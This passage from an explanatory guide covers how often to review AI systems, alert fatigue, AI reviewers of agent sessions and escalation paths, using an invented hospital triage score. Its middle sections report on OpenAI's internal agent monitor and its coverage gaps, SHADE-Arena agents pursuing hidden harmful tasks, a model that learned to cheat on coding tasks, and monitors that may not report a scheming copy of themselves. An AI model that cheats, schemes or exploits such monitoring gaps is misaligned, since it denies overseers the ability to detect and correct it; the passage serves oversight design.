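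It is consistent with the two formulas, which answer a different question. When the hospital's data link breaks, the next patient can get a wrong score, so P and F are almost the same moment and there is no warning period to divide in half. Every check comes after the harm has started and can only limit it. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often links break and how much harm each day of failure does. Maintenance engineers make the same distinction. Berneski uses the failure rate to schedule tests for hidden failures, such as the broken switch, and the P-F interval to schedule inspections of parts that give warning.

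Severity also affects the interval for parts that do give warning, because a single inspection can miss the signs. West quotes a formula from a US Navy aviation manual for the number of inspections needed within the P-F interval:

*n* = ln(*M*)/ln(1 − θ).

Here θ is the chance that one inspection notices the problem, and *M* is the acceptable chance that all *n* inspections miss it. In West's example, 12 hidden bolts hold up a structure that could kill its operator if four of them failed. The warning period (the P-F interval) is two years, an inspection notices a loosening bolt 90% of the time, and the owner accepts a one in 100,000 chance that every inspection misses it. That requires five inspections in two years, or one about every five months, whereas inspecting at half the P-F interval would have meant one a year.

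The hospital could apply the formula to slow drift. Suppose the share of missing inputs rises by one percentage point a month, a reviewer can first notice the rise at 5%, and the scores become dangerous at 11%. The warning period is then six months. If each review has an 80% chance of noticing the drift and the hospital accepts a one-in-1,000 chance of missing it altogether, it needs a review about every six weeks. If it accepted a one-in-ten chance, a review about every four months would be enough. The maintenance engineers are right to the extent that the frequency of such drift affects neither answer.

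The formula assumes that misses are independent, but a reviewer who doesn't know that missing inputs matter will probably overlook them every time. The length of the warning period is also usually a guess for AI systems. In Kopanitsa's study, missing inputs sometimes gave no warning, because the risk estimates worsened at the same time.

### How many cases to read

"We check every day" could mean that someone reads one record or all 400. The interval determines how long a fault waits for a check, while coverage, the share of activity that people examine, affects whether the check finds anything. If a fault spoils a share *p* of the outputs and a reviewer reads *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one spoiled output is

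1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1% and 20 reviews a day, the chance of finding at least one spoiled case is about 18% a day, and the first turns up after about 5.5 days on average. Reaching a 95% chance of finding one takes 299 reviews, or 15 days at that pace. These figures come from the Navy formula again, treating each record as an inspection with a 1% chance of revealing the fault.

The average delay is 1/(*pm*) + *T*/2, where *m* is the number of cases read per day. The first term is the time until a spoiled case enters the sample, and the second is the time until somebody reads it. The table compares three ways of working. The first two take the same effort.

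| Share of outputs spoiled | 20 cases every day | 140 cases once a week | 40 cases every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6 days | 3.6 days | 0.5 days |
| 1% | 5.5 days | 8.5 days | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 50.5 days | 53.5 days | 25.5 days |

When a fault spoils every output, reviewing cases daily instead of weekly cuts the delay in finding it by more than 80%, while reviewing twice as many cases barely shortens it. Daily review helps little when a fault spoils only one output in 1,000, so a hospital that wants to find such rare faults has to review more cases or choose them better.

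Reviewers can choose cases better by adding some that are more likely to show a problem. NIST's 2011 guide, *Information Security Continuous Monitoring for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, allows organisations to target particular items in addition to a random sample, but warns that non-random samples can introduce bias. In the earlier example, about 600 patients a month had chest pain, so a random sample of 20 cases a day would include only about one of them. Reading ten extra chest-pain cases a day would tell the hospital much more about that group, but it would have to leave those cases out when estimating the overall error rate.

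These sample sizes also assume that a reviewer who sees a spoiled case will recognise it as something that should never happen. That is true of a score based on a blank oxygen reading, but may not be true of a score that is one level too low, because the system always gets some scores wrong. If a fault raises the error rate from its normal 4% to 5%, one wrong score in the sample doesn't show that anything has changed. The hospital would need about 2,600 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level, which would take more than four months at 20 a day. Daily reading is good for finding strange cases, but detecting small changes in a rate requires the charts described earlier or a much larger sample.

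### One model in three settings

The same model needs a different review schedule depending on how its output is used. In the first setting, a nurse sees the urgency score and decides what to do. In the second, the score places the patient in the queue automatically. In the third, an AI agent uses the score overnight, without supervision, to order tests, move patients to fast-track care and tell some of them to see their own doctor in the morning.

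If a fault produces 20 wrong scores a day in each setting and nurses correct 80% of them in the first, four a day reach patients there, compared with all 20 in the other two. Suppose each wrong score that reaches a patient does €500 of harm on average when it affects only the waiting time, and €5,000 when the agent acts on it, because a patient the agent sends home is no longer in the building. The daily harm is €2,000, €10,000 and €100,000. With the earlier figures of €500 per check and two faults a year, the cost formula gives intervals of 9.6, 4.3 and 1.4 days between checks.

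| Part of the schedule | Nurse checks the score | Score sets the queue | Agent acts unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check on every patient | Alert after three missing oxygen readings in a row | Same alert; a nurse places any patient without a reading | Same alert; the agent cannot act on a patient without a reading |
| Expert review of all signals | Weekly | Twice a week | Daily |
| Random cases read each day | 10 | 20 | 60 |
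| Average time to see a fault that spoils 1% of outputs | 10.5 days | 5.5 days | 2.2 days |
| Trend review for slow drift | Monthly | Monthly | Every three weeks |
| After a model update | Read 100 of the first day's scores | Read 299 of the first day's scores | Read 299 scores before the agent may act on them |

Harm per day is 50 times greater in the third setting than in the first, but expert reviews are only seven times as frequent, because their frequency rises with the square root of the harm. Even a daily review of an agent would find a fault, on average, half a day after the agent had begun sending people home. For actions that take effect at once and are hard to undo, the important control is the automatic block, and reviews mainly find what the block failed to stop.

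The trend review schedule changes least between settings, as expected from the maintenance argument, because drift develops at the same speed whoever uses the score. With the same six-month warning period and an 80% chance of noticing the drift at each review, the hospital might accept a one in 100 chance of missing it in the first setting, one in 1,000 in the second and one in 100,000 in the third. The reviews would then be about nine, six and three and a half weeks apart, respectively. A monthly meeting is frequent enough for the first two settings, with some margin.

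The first column depends on nurses continuing to question the scores. If they stop, the 80% falls, and the hospital is in effect in the second setting with the first setting's schedule. The weekly review should therefore also cover the share of scores that nurses override. At two minutes a case, the daily reading takes 20 minutes in the first setting, 40 in the second and two hours in the third, so the agent's schedule needs a dedicated reviewer.

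### Events that should bring a review forward

Some faults are much more likely at particular times, so the assumption that faults begin at random doesn't hold for them. Event-driven reviews are timed to catch these faults. *Guideline E-23*, from OSFI, Canada's banking and insurance regulator, lists events that should prompt a model review, including changes to the model or its supporting components, breaches of performance limits, and significant changes in data. NIST mentions incidents, new threats, and significant changes to a system or its surroundings. Four events matter most for the hospital.

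**After a model update**, the old baseline may no longer apply, and any fault in the update affects patients from the first hour. A reviewer who reads 299 scores has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that spoils 1% of scores. The hospital produces that many in about 18 hours, and one person can read them in about ten. Reading only 100 gives a 63% chance, which may be enough when a nurse also sees every score. Since providers do not always announce updates, a program should send an alert whenever the version number in the log changes.

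If the hospital group installs the system in a second emergency department, the first department's record is weak evidence of how the system will perform there. Staff at the second site may enter vital signs later or use different codes for presenting complaints. The second site needs its own baseline and, until it has one, the review schedule for a new installation.

**A new population.** Suppose a nearby children's clinic closes and children begin to make up 5% of the hospital's patients. A daily random sample of 20 patients would include one child on average, so staff would need ten months to review 299 children. If they read every child's score instead, they would need 15 days.

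**A cluster of complaints** should lead to a review, though neither OSFI's list nor NIST's mentions complaints. Users noticed the faults in Anthropic's Claude before the company's evaluations detected them. If seven reports arrive in a week when two is normal, the review should happen the same day. The reviewer can start with the reported cases and then look for similar ones that nobody reported.

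A change in how people use the score is a trigger for review that is easy to overlook. If the hospital moves from the first setting to the second, the model and its patients stay the same and none of the four events occurs, but under the assumptions above, five times as many wrong scores reach patients. OSFI lists a material change in a model's use as a reason to reassess its risk rating, which determines how often the institution must review and monitor the model.

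### What existing rules require

The EU AI Act requires proportionate monitoring but does not set a review interval. Rules for payment cards, government computers and bank models have addressed the same problem for longer.

| Rule | Interval | How an organisation sets the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card standard, version 4.0.1 (2024) | At least daily for security events and critical systems | A documented risk analysis for other systems |
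| NIST's guide to security monitoring (2011) | None | Nine or so criteria, including how often a control changes and how serious a failure would be |
| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 (2026) | None | The nature of the model, the availability of new data and the model's importance |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 (from 1 May 2027) | None | The model's risk rating |
| US federal information security law (2002) | At least annually | The system's level of risk |

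The payment card standard is the strictest, requiring companies to review security events, the logs of systems that handle card data, and the logs of other critical systems at least once a day. Since 31 March 2025 they have had to use automated tools for this, because the volume of data makes manual review difficult even for one or two systems. Companies choose the interval for less critical equipment. The PCI Security Standards Council's *To which devices does PCI DSS Requirement 10.4.2 apply?* gives stock-control systems and print servers as possible examples.

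Assessors read the policy, interview staff, observe the daily review and, for the less critical systems, examine the documented results. The company must also deal with any anomalies it finds. A hospital could use almost the same structure, with at least a daily review of anything that affects a patient's place in the queue. It would have to check for different things, though, because security log reviews are meant to find intruders, and a triage system can harm patients without anyone having broken in.

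By contrast, NIST's guide gives criteria for choosing an interval rather than setting one. One criterion is volatility, meaning how often a safeguard is likely to change. Even within user account management, for example, NIST suggests checking the list of account types rarely but checking more often that the accounts of departed staff no longer work. The AI equivalent would be to check the flow of vital signs every minute and the list of authorised users every quarter. NIST also ties some intervals to outside events. If a manufacturer issues software patches monthly, the organisation might scan that product for weaknesses at least monthly.

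Rules for bank models have moved away from fixed minimum review frequencies, as the US rules for federal agencies' AI did in 2025. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that told banks to review each model at least once a year. Under the new guidance, banks decide how often to produce monitoring reports, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow the guidance. They may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

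SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not an agent that approves refunds. Generative and agentic systems have the least specific guidance for now, although KPMG (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to ask for information on AI models, including these two types.

Canada's guideline is also based on risk, but it covers any AI model that a federally regulated bank or insurer uses. Austin and Ariganello (2026) report in *New E-23 Model Risk Management Guidelines* that it replaces a 2017 text for deposit-taking institutions. Under the guideline, every institution should keep a list of its models that gives, for each one with more than negligible risk, the dates of its last and next reviews. An inspector can compare these dates with the model's risk rating to see whether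 a review is overdue, although the regulator has not set any interval.

Some laws still require at least one review a year. The US Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required agencies to assess security controls as often as the risk warranted, and at least annually (Route Fifty, 2011). New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools requires a bias audit no more than a year before an employer uses the tool. A yearly check suits slow changes and can catch a neglected system. If it were the only check on the triage score, a fault would go undetected for six months on average.

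### The case for and against fixed intervals

The best argument for reviewing at fixed intervals is that some faults give no signal that would prompt a review. The intensive-care system in Kopanitsa's study deteriorated although nobody had changed it, so a schedule based only on model updates would never have triggered a review. Fixed intervals also limit how long a fault that the review can detect goes unnoticed, and they make a missed review easy to spot.

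The arguments against using one review interval for the whole system are mostly about waste. An interval short enough to catch a broken data link is much too short for slow drift, so any single choice will be wrong for most faults. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) compared ways of maintaining a platform's forecasting models. Manual monitoring took 60 hours of an engineer's time a month and cost $3,883, while retraining the models every day took 49 hours. The study's automated method cost about $775 a month, and on-demand monitoring cost about 10% more. Errors in these forecasts soon became apparent, so the savings would probably be smaller in a hospital that learns its outcomes late or never.

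The objections apply more to a single fixed interval than to a fixed maximum. The hospital can set a maximum gap between reviews for each signal, review sooner when events call for it, and require a written reason for postponing a review because of a quiet period. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* likewise does not rank real-time monitoring above scheduled or mixed monitoring. It bases the choice on how late the evidence arrives, how severe a failure would be, what monitoring costs and how much judgement it requires. A program can count missing readings after every patient, but deciding whether women with chest pain are getting the right scores takes a month of cases and someone who understands them.

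Berneski recommends adjusting review intervals based on what inspections find, and NIST suggests checking controls with known weaknesses more often until they are fixed. Lengthening an interval calls for more care than shortening it, because a year without findings may mean either that the system is sound or that the checks cannot detect its faults.

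## Who reviews the alerts: people, AI reviewers and their error rates

Frequent checks find faults sooner but produce more alerts, and somebody has to judge each one. An AI reviewer, a model that reads another AI system's records and flags suspect cases, can judge them first. Both people and AI reviewers miss some real problems and flag some harmless cases. When real problems are rare, the rate of false flags largely determines how much work is left for people.

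### Why most alerts about rare problems are false

Suppose a company's AI agents run a million sessions a month, and 100 of those sessions contain a real problem. An AI reviewer reads every session, catches 99% of the problems and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions. It therefore flags 99 real problems and 9,999 harmless sessions, so about 1% of its 10,098 alerts are real.

In general, let π be the share of sessions with a real problem, *c* the share of problems the reviewer catches and *f* the share of harmless sessions it flags. Then

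share of alerts that are real = π*c* / (π*c* + (1 − π)*f*).

A better catch rate barely changes the share of alerts that are real. A reviewer that caught all 100 problems would add one alert, and the share would still be about 1%. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 9%. For half the alerts to be real, the reviewer could flag only about one harmless session in 10,000.

An AI reviewer that works well for a common fault can raise too many false alerts to be useful for a rare one. Suppose the hospital's system normally gets 4% of its urgency scores wrong, or 16 a day, and an AI reviewer catches 75% of those and flags 5% of the correct scores. It would raise about 31 alerts a day, 12 of them real, and a nurse could work through them. Now suppose the hospital wants to find patients whose records the system has mixed up with someone else's, which happens to one patient in 10,000. With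 the same error rates, the reviewer would raise about 500 false alerts in the 25 days it takes, on average, for one such case to occur, and it might still miss the case.

A second review stage can cut the workload sharply. In the table, a slower, more thorough reviewer reads only the 10,098 alerts from the million sessions and keeps 95% of the real ones. People then spend ten minutes on each remaining alert.

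| Arrangement | Alerts for people | Real problems among them | Share real | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 10,098 | 99 | 1% | 1,683 |
| Second stage keeps 2% of false alerts | 294 | 94 | 32% | 49 |
| Second stage keeps 20% of false alerts | 2,094 | 94 | 4.5% | 349 |

The table includes the last row because 2% may be optimistic. The first stage has already flagged the harmless sessions that reach the second, so a second model with similar training and the same evidence will probably flag many of them again. The second stage works better with new evidence, such as the user's original request, which may show that a deletion was intended.

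Grouping helps when many alerts have one cause. When the hospital's data link breaks, a program could send a single alert listing the patients instead of one alert per patient. At the company, 120 of the 200 remaining false alerts might come from one nightly job that deletes old files. Once a reviewer has traced the first alert to that job, the other 119 take a few minutes. The reviewer should still open some of them, because an agent that wrongly deleted files at the same hour would look much like the clean-up job.

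Ranking matters when there are more alerts than staff can read. If staff can read only 100 of the 294 alerts and pick them at random, they will find about 32 real problems. If the ranking puts 80% of the real problems in the top 100 and staff read those, they will find 75. The other 194 alerts go unread either way, so ranking alerts without enough staff to read them all works like setting a stricter threshold, even though nobody decided to set one.

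### People miss what they rarely see

Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss some of the real problems put in front of them, which the arithmetic so far doesn't account for. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search simulated luggage for target objects. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites this four-fold increase and attributes it partly to habit, since people who keep answering "nothing there" may start to answer too quickly.

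Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The second figure comes from undercover tests at US airports, so rarity was not the only difficulty. Drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. An alert queue in which 1% of cases are real is well within the range where this effect matters. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that the share is often even lower in cancer screening and baggage checks.

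Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to help people find more of the rare targets, including having them search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. The only one that worked was to give searchers short bursts in which targets were common and they learned whether each answer was right. This also made them raise more false alarms.

These results strengthen the case for a second stage. Without one, 1% of the alerts in the queue are real, and if people miss 30% of those, they find 69 of the company's 99 real problems. With a second stage, a third of the alerts are real, and if people miss 10% of those, they find 85 of the 94 that reach them. That is about 15 more, even though the second stage discards five real problems. The size of the gain is uncertain because the 10% is a guess between the laboratory figures, and reading an agent's log is different from searching a picture.

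Attention also fades with time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying radar operators, had volunteers watch a plain clock face for two hours. The pointer moved one step a second and occasionally jumped two steps. The volunteers missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Reading cases is less monotonous, but a hospital that schedules two hours of reading a day would be sensible to split it into shorter sessions.

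### When people stop responding

*Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports that devices in adult intensive-care units produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and that more than 80% of alarms require no clinical action. Staff become desensitised to such frequent, mostly unnecessary alarms and respond late or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue.

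*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* is a review that covers a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. Someone had silenced the alarm. Staff resuscitated the patient, but the recovery was "less than ideal".

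The share of false alarms seems to matter as well as the total number of alarms. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* surveyed just over 200 nurses. Average fatigue scores were 27.6 where fewer than 30% of alarms were non-actionable, 31.2 where 30% to 50% were, and 35.4 where more than 70% were. The survey can't show whether non-actionable alarms cause fatigue, since a tired nurse may also be quicker to judge an alarm useless.

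Better instructions help a little. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compares how nurses responded to alarms before and after they received an alarm manual. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs and then either dealt with the cause or told a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. Even with the manual, nurses silenced, delayed, ignored or deactivated more than half of the alarms without taking these steps.

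Industrial control rooms have had the same problem for decades, and the process industries have estimated how many alarms an operator can handle. ISA-18.2, a US standard on alarm systems for plants such as refineries, treats an average of about six alarms an hour per operator as very likely to be acceptable and about 12 as the most that is manageable. EEMUA 191, a British guide, has a similar target. By comparison, 820 alarms a day from a single patient is about 34 an hour. Both documents also warn about floods of more than roughly ten alarms in ten minutes. In July 1994, two operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion, according to the British safety regulator.

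The limit on AI alerts has to come from the time each investigation takes, so an organisation shouldn't copy the figure of six an hour. A plant operator can often deal with an alarm in a minute or two, but working out why an agent deleted a file might take 20 minutes. At that rate, somebody who spends half of an eight-hour shift on such alerts can investigate 12. The organisation should measure how long investigations take before setting thresholds.

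Security teams do the work most similar to reviewing AI alerts, because they also read computer logs for signs of rare and sometimes deliberate harm. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, describes how analysts cope with long streams of uninformative alerts. They write rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity, and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. Each habit usually saves time but can cause them to miss an attack. A severity score is a prediction, so an analyst who reads only the highest-severity alerts will miss any attack that the tool ranked too low.

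*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) examines a way to reduce the number of alerts. Risk-based alerting gives each suspicious event a few points and sends an alert only when one user or machine has accumulated enough of them. Like CUSUM, it adds up weak evidence, and it has a similar weakness, since an attack that consists of a single event may never reach the threshold.

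The paper cites a 2022 interview and survey study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic whose title begins "99% false positives". That figure happens to match the arithmetic above, but it reflects what analysts told the researchers and is not a measured rate. Many of the alarms the analysts complained about had correctly detected unusual behaviour that turned out to be legitimate. A more accurate detector would not help much with these alarms. The reviewer needs context, such as a calendar of planned maintenance.

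### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI uses an AI reviewer to monitor its staff's coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the system as it was in March. After a session ended, GPT-5.4 Thinking read all of it, including the messages, the agent's written reasoning, and every tool call and its result. The reviewer assigned the session a category and a severity level. People saw only the sessions that looked problematic, which protected employees' privacy.

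In five months the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 produced alerts of moderate severity, which two internal teams investigated. Many of these came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. The reviewer flagged every session that employees had reported separately, and it found others that they would probably have missed.

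Even if "tens of millions" means only 20 million, at most one session in 20,000 produced a moderate alert. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate properly. But a low alert rate doesn't show how many problems the reviewer missed, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure this in real traffic. Agreement with employees' reports is weak evidence because those reports cover only problems that a person had already noticed.

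According to IT Brief UK, the reported 30 minutes run from the end of a session to the AI's review. Suppose an agent deletes a file at 9:05 and its session ends at 13:00. The AI's review could then come as late as 13:30, almost four and a half hours after the deletion, and a person would still have to read the alert. Waiting for the session to end adds little delay when sessions are short, but it could account for nearly all of the detection delay when an agent works for days.

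OpenAI partly addressed this for one long-running model by July. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a session as it develops and can pause it and alert the user. The user then decides whether the monitor was wrong and the work should continue. This involves a person early, but that person wants the task finished and may get used to clicking "continue" if most pauses are unnecessary. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has been reducing needless interruptions since.

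OpenAI reported in March that its system covered more than 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, and that the rest was mainly in unusual or local setups. A three-week outside examination in July and August, described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), produced a lower estimate. The examiners had access to OpenAI's code, documentation and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that around 10% of the coding-agent traffic that should have been monitored between May and July probably was not, though the uncertainty was substantial. OpenAI fixed that gap during the examination and has since expanded the system.

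A reviewer can catch problems only in the sessions it reads. If it reads 90% of sessions and catches 99% of the problems in them, it catches about 89% of problems overall, and fewer if problems are more common in the sessions it doesn't read. Sessions with unusual setups might well be both unread and more prone to problems. OpenAI's monitoring was already running on 26 June, when an agent misbehaved in the episode that the company discovered only in September. It is unclear whether the monitor covered that session.

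By late October, a series of stages had replaced the single reviewer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small programs that look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations), a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, a second automated investigation and finally a human response. This order fits the base-rate arithmetic, since a check that takes little compute reads everything and slower, more careful checks read what remains. How often the stages make the same mistake matters more than the error rate of each stage.

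### How accurate AI reviewers are

Published accuracy figures come almost entirely from tests. OpenAI's monitor had a perfect result in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but the company considered the test easier than real use in several respects. Even if a reviewer catches 100 out of 100 test cases, its true miss rate could be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). Low false-alarm rates are harder to establish, because a tester would need about 30,000 harmless sessions without a single false alarm to show that a reviewer flags fewer than one in 10,000.

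AI reviewers do worse on harder tests. In *SHADE-Arena* (2025), Kutasov, Sun and colleagues gave AI agents an ordinary task along with a hidden harmful one, and had other models judge the records. The best reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.87 on AUROC, the measure used earlier for ranking patients. That is a weak score for catching rare problems. If the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless sessions both follow normal curves of equal width, a reviewer with that AUROC that flags 1% of harmless sessions catches only about 23% of harmful ones. Current models are much stronger, so the figure is more useful for showing the limits of AUROC than for judging today's reviewers.

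An AI reviewer's accuracy can depend as much on what it reads as on which model it is. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A reviewer that saw the model's written reasoning caught 95% of one class of cheating, while one that saw only the model's actions and final output caught 60%. The urgency model in the invented hospital writes no reasoning, so an AI reviewer there would have to rely on the patient's data and the nurse's notes.

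Results are likely to be worse in use than in a test. Testers usually build their cases from problems they already know about, which are easier to recognise. The harmless cases are often too tidy, whereas real sessions contain half-finished jobs, odd requests and broken tools that can look like misconduct. As with tests before release, some models can recognise a test, and updating the agent or the reviewer makes the result out of date.

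The mix of cases changes too. If half the cases in a test are real problems, 99% of alerts from the 99% and 1% reviewer at the start of this section will be correct. Among the company's million sessions, only 1% will be, even though the reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate are the same. A supplier that advertises "99% of alerts are correct" may therefore be reporting honestly and still mislead a buyer. The buyer should ask for both error rates and for the share of real problems in the test.

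An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the model it monitors, particularly if both are versions of the same model, and a model that was deliberately working against its developer might not report a copy of itself. OpenAI said in March that it had seen no evidence of motives beyond the assigned task, such as scheming, but that finding rests partly on the monitor whose reliability is in question. It helps to add reviewers built on different models, if their errors differ, and to have people check some sessions independently.

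### Should an AI agent answer the alert first?

When an AI reviewer reads sessions, people still have to do the investigation. In August 2026, two software engineers disagreed about whether AI agents should take over much of the investigation too. They were discussing faults in ordinary software, but anyone who receives alerts about an AI system faces the same choice.

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that the usual arrangements exist because human attention is scarce. Organisations set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, and so miss weak early signs of serious failures. Tane calls alert fatigue "a rationing mechanism for eyeballs" and argues that better thresholds can't cure it. If an agent can investigate an alert at almost no cost, Tane argues, an organisation should want far more alerts. The agent would close false alarms with its reasoning attached, propose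 repairs for people to approve, and wake someone only for a problem it could not solve, with the evidence already assembled.

The economic part of the argument is sound, since an AI agent that read alerts first would let the company in the earlier example have all 10,098 reviewed. Tane, who is building a company on this idea, also proposes a modest trial in which a team gives an agent read-only access, assigns it the noisiest alert and compares its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks.

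The trial is weaker than it looks, because the noisiest alert is usually false. Suppose it fires 50 times in two weeks and 1 in 100 of its alerts is real. The trial then has about a 60% chance of including no real problem, in which case an agent that closed every alert unread would agree with the engineers every time. A fairer trial would include old alerts that turned out to be real.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to resolve many incidents but worries about the ones they can't. An agent complex enough to handle many situations is also hard for people to reason about. Hochstein fears that an agent facing a problem it doesn't understand will try a repair that makes matters worse, then try another, instead of handing the problem over. By the time people join, they face the original fault plus the effects of the failed repairs, and they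 may also have to deal with an agent that is still making changes.

Much of the disagreement is about permission to act. Hochstein's scenario requires an agent that can change a live system without asking, while the agent in Tane's trial can only read. Tane's longer-term design lets the agent fix some problems automatically. Even a read-only agent can do harm by closing a real alert, so nobody is called. At 2 a.m. on the hospital's bad Tuesday, an agent might have concluded, as a tired analyst might, that the missing oxygen readings were due to routine maintenance.

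Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an AI agent that responds first when the company's systems for building and testing software fail. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Fixed rules generate the alerts, and the agent helps decide whether one can wait until morning. Its fixes most often go to an engineer, who reviews and merges them. The author, an Anthropic engineer, reports that the agent isn't always right the first time.

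This is good evidence that the arrangement is workable and saves effort. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because the article promotes a product and gives no figure for how often the agent wrongly let a real problem wait. A failed software test also does less harm than a failed triage score. The hospital could reasonably let an agent close low-severity alerts, with people checking a sample of those it closed. An alert that could mean immediate harm should reach the person on duty and the agent at the same time, and the agent's analysis can follow a few minutes later.

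### What people still have to do

Even with good AI reviewers, people need to read some unflagged cases, because reading only the alerts uncovers false alarms but not missed errors. In the hospital, the AI reviewer that catches 75% of wrong scores misses about four a day among 369 unflagged patients. If staff read 20 randomly chosen unflagged cases each day, they would find six or seven missed errors in a month, enough to roughly estimate the catch rate.

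Reading a random sample works badly for very rare problems. If people read 300 of the company's 990,000 unflagged sessions and find nothing, as many as 1% of those sessions, or nearly 10,000, could still contain a problem. They can do better by also reading sessions that fell just below the reviewer's threshold, and planted cases can provide some of the missing evidence. The random sample is still worthwhile because it can reveal a large failure in the reviewer, such as a category of session that it never flags. Reading the sample also keeps staff familiar with normal behaviour, which they will need to know if they have to take over from an agent.

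People also have to judge new kinds of problems. An AI reviewer works from categories and instructions that people wrote, usually after earlier incidents. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured, so the company paused access and wrote new tests based on those failures. People can tell an AI reviewer to flag anything strange that fits no category, but they then have to decide whether each case is harmless, whether it needs a new category, and whether older records contain similar cases.

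A program can make only some of the decisions about stopping a system. It can safely pause the hospital's score after three missing oxygen readings, because a needless pause gives the nurses some extra work, while failing to pause could lead to a death. Turning the score back on is riskier and should require a person. A person should also make the harder decisions that no threshold can settle. If the score seems to place women with chest pain too low but helps staff find other urgent patients sooner, switching it off would protect some people but put others at risk. Someone with the authority to make that choice has to be reachable when the evidence arrives.

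## How escalation paths are designed

The person who first sees an alert can rarely switch the system off. An escalation path is the written plan for reporting an anomaly to someone who can, with a time limit for each step and instructions for when nobody answers. Along with phone numbers, staff need to know which problems justify waking someone at night and what they may do while they wait.

### The parts of a path

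A severity level is a class of anomaly with a set response and deadline. Its definition should use conditions that staff can observe, so that two people looking at the same screen would pick the same level. For example, staff can check whether three patients in a row got a score without an oxygen reading, but they could disagree about whether a fault is a "serious malfunction". The hospital could use the four levels below, which have letters because the urgency scores already have numbers and "it's a 2" could otherwise mean a patient or a fault.

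| Level | Triggers (any one is enough) | Owner, then deputy | Time to decide | If nobody decides | Who may close the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three patients in a row scored without an oxygen reading; a patient scored 4 or 5 collapses in the waiting room | Senior doctor on duty, then nurse in charge | 15 minutes | The score goes off, or stays off | Patient-safety officer |
| B | Urgent share outside its limits while nurses raise twice as many scores as usual; seven reports of odd scores in a week; gap between women and men above the fixed standard; unannounced model update | Clinical safety lead on call, then senior doctor on duty | 1 hour | The case moves to level A | Patient-safety officer |
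| C | CUSUM alarm while overrides stay normal; missing readings reach 5% | Data analyst, then a second analyst | 1 working day | The case moves to level B | Clinical safety lead |
| D | One odd score that harmed nobody; a gap in readings that ended within minutes | Data analyst, then a second analyst | Next weekly review | The case moves to level C | Data analyst |

Each owner is a role that somebody holds on every shift, and a rota gives that person's name and number. Suppose each person answers a call within five minutes 90% of the time. Calling the owner and then the deputy would fail more often than the 1% expected if their absences were unrelated, because they are often related. After a motorway crash, for example, the senior doctor and the nurse in charge would both be busy with casualties, just when the score was ranking the most patients. The last step of the path therefore shouldn't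 depend on anybody answering. If nobody answers, a program switches the score off after 15 minutes at level A and after 75 minutes at level B.

The owners and deputies at levels A and B may suspend the score without asking anyone. They need that freedom to meet the AI Act's duty to suspend. Turning the score back on should require the senior doctor's agreement and evidence that the fault is gone.

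Switching off the AI system is safe only if the fallback works. If assessing a patient without the system's score takes a nurse two minutes longer, an average hour with 17 arrivals needs about 34 extra minutes of nursing, and an hour with 30 arrivals needs an extra nurse. Managers have to plan where that nurse will come from when they write the rota, or the doctor will hesitate to switch the system off.

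Escalation paths also need a rule for closing cases, because otherwise a technician might close one as soon as the data link is restored. The patient-safety officer should close a level A case only after confirming that the provider has removed the cause, that staff have reassessed the affected patients and that someone has decided whether to report the case.

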